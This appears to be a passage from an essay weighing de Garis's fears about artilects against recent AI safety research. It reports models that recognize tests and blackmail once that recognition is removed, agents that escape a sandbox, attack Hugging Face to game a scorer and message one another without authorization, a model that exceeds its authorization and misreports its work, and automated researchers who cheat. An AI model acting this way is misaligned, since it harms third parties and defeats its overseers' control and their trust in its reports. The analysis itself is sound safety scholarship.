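Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary requests for code, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" ranked high as it began its answer, while a normal model showed almost none of them. Another had a hidden aim of getting high scores from the biased programs that rated it during training, and the words "reward" and "bias" appeared even on neutral questions. Friendly AI needs this kind of inspection, which de Garis's way of building machines seemed to rule out. But the researchers already knew what was wrong with these models, which made it much easier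 to choose which words to look for.

One of the lens's findings supports de Garis's distrust of tests. In an experiment that Anthropic uses to tempt its models, Claude runs a company's email and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail. But Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers removed the patterns for these words and similar ones, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour had depended in part on recognizing a test, which is what Hinton worries about and what Yudkowsky and colleagues had warned of. A laboratory that can detect and remove this recognition can at least test its models better.

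The lens misses a great deal. The patterns it finds never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's state, and the model can do much of its work without them. When the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", Claude called the language French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't claim that reading these patterns is enough to catch a dangerous model, since a bad habit that training has reinforced often enough might become as automatic as grammar and not show up in them.

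Another gap matters more for artilects. The lens can name a concept only if the model's vocabulary has a single entry for it, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. Today's models may be fairly easy to read because they learned from human writing. If a far superior mind used ideas that no person has, a list of human words might convey almost nothing about its plans.

The researchers also used their findings to change the behaviour of a small version of Claude. They trained it to give a principled answer if somebody interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. They tested it without such interruptions, but its score for dishonesty in reports on its own work still fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 is the worst. When they removed the patterns that the training had strengthened, the score rose back to 0.22. So people can locate at least one good disposition inside a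 neural network. But anyone who can locate it can also delete it, and that could one day include a machine that can edit itself and has some reason to do so.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that take many actions to complete a task, could solve hard cybersecurity problems. The agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and that OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

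OpenAI let three outside researchers spend a total of six days at the company for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found about 1,200 agents that had been exchanging messages without authorization, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents could already produce answers without solving the problems as intended. Forlini reports that they spent most of their effort trying to convince the automatic scorer that the answers were legitimate, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

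Nothing suggests that the agents bore Hugging Face any ill will. They were pursuing a score, and another company's computers held information that would help. An evolved household robot that cares only about its owner's reports would go wrong in much the same way. The incident is good evidence that training by score can produce behaviour nobody wanted, and that a developer can fail to notice it for days. It also fits de Garis's complaint that people would have to run a machine to find out what it would do.

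The attack is weaker evidence about artilects. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and people discovered what had happened and responded. The investigators also worked out why the agents had joined in by reading their written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, so these machines were not beyond human understanding. One of the investigators, in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get.

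In September OpenAI ran into a related problem, this time before release. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved the model after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond what users had authorized without checking with them, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at completing complex tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

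The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had stayed within its authorized scope better than the one before it, according to OpenAI, though the company was grading its own product. So the same quality improved in one version and got worse in the next, despite engineers' efforts to preserve it, and OpenAI still has to investigate why. If people can't yet reliably carry a good disposition from one model to its successor, there is some reason to doubt that a self-modifying machine would manage it at first. But OpenAI's tests caught the problem in time, because people could still understand what the model had done wrong.

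### Machines that correct other machines

Good hoped that an ultraintelligent machine would tell people how to control it. Researchers have begun to test a modest version of this idea by having AI systems work on alignment, the problem of making other AI systems behave as people intend. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported an attempt to correct ten common faults, including deception, flattery, power seeking and cheating for reward. They used Claude Opus 4.8 as the researcher and mostly small open models, with 2 to 7 billion weights, as the patients. For each fault, the process went as follows:

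1. Five copies of Claude read a survey of earlier work and a list of results so far, and each proposes a training method.
2. Another copy checks the code and rejects forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.
3. The method trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scores the model on three to five public tests of the fault. It rejects the method if the model has become clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.
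5. The five copies share their results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

On each test, a method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues multiplied the scores together and took the appropriate root, so a method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on the third would score zero. This meant the researchers couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easy tests.

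For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test that the automated researchers had never seen. The gains held up on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight human researchers with AI safety experience proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent.

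The comparison favors the machines, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the automated figure was the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. The corrections also lowered scores for following instructions for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These drops passed the check in step four because it could reliably detect only larger ones.

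Chen and colleagues also confirmed that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In most of them, the researcher reran the same method, hoping for a lucky score, but in a few it disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best came from cheating. They warn that these systems were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

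The strongest recent evidence against de Garis is that people have used capable machines to make other machines behave better, quickly and on many faults at once. This evidence applies best to faults that already have good tests. Public tests exist for well-known problems such as flattery and deception, but not for faults that nobody has thought of.

Where no test exists, people would have to judge the automated research themselves. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives several reasons to expect them to miss errors. A system under pressure to satisfy reviewers will tend to make the mistakes they are least likely to catch. Its mistakes may not look like human ones, and it may offer arguments that no human can evaluate. Copies of one model may also share blind spots, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between people. Chen and colleagues' set-up has this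 weakness, since one copy of Claude checks another's code. All these problems would be worse with a vastly superior adviser, and Good's hope would depend on people trusting an answer they couldn't check.

### Copies, checks and successors

De Garis's fear of mutation fits today's systems badly. The mind of a trained model, as far as it has one, is a list of numbers. A model with 72 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 144 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Anyone with the file can copy it exactly and check the copy with a 256-bit cryptographic checksum, which has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of missing an accidental change. Developers can also save every version of a model, as nobody can with a brain, and go back to an earlier one if a later one turns out badly.

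This would work equally well for a superior machine if its mind were a digital file and people could still run the check, but not for artilects that grow from mutating instructions, as de Garis imagined. Engineers have had good reasons to avoid such machines, since a company wants each customer to get the product it tested.

A model can still behave differently even if its file is unchanged. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on only two models, and they behaved as they did partly because they were reading one another's messages. Comparing checksums would have shown nothing wrong. The Terrans have a similar worry about household robots that keep learning. Checksums also don't help when developers change a model deliberately, as OpenAI did between the two versions of Astra.

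Today's AI systems come closest to deliberate self-modification when they help build their successors. Claude doesn't rewrite its own weights at will, but it does a growing share of this work. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact percentage.

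One of Chen and colleagues' experiments shows what this might mean for goals. They had Claude Sonnet 5 correct the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could change the model only by writing training data. It tried more than 50 sets in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model's score in a simulated audit to 65 per cent. The released version, after full training, scored 72 per cent.

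People decided which ten faults counted and how to score them, so the machine that did the correcting did not choose the goals. It was not protecting goals of its own either. The experiment gives some reason to hope that a weaker machine can help people improve a stronger one, but it provides no evidence on whether a machine in charge of its own redesign would refuse Gandhi's pill.

### How large a gap has anyone tested?

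Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are very close in general ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. De Garis had a vastly larger gap in mind. Chen and colleagues confirmed their methods for single faults on models at most 4.7 times the size of the ones they started with.

Existing systems know more than any person and write much faster. In the attack on Hugging Face, they acted for days before their makers noticed. But people can still understand what these systems have done, usually by reading it, and can still switch them off. An artilect, as de Garis defined it, would remove both advantages, and nobody can tell from the present record whether the methods that work now would fail gradually or all at once.

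Researchers can study the problem on a small scale by having a weak model, standing in for people, supervise the training of a stronger one, standing in for a superior machine. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, AI agents looked for better ways to do this and outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) still presents what to do once models become smarter than people as a research question.

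The small-scale experiment leaves out the hardest part of the real problem. Researchers can tell whether the weak model's supervision worked because they can judge the strong model's answers themselves. If a machine were far more capable than any person, people would be in the weak model's position, and nobody could check the machine's answers.
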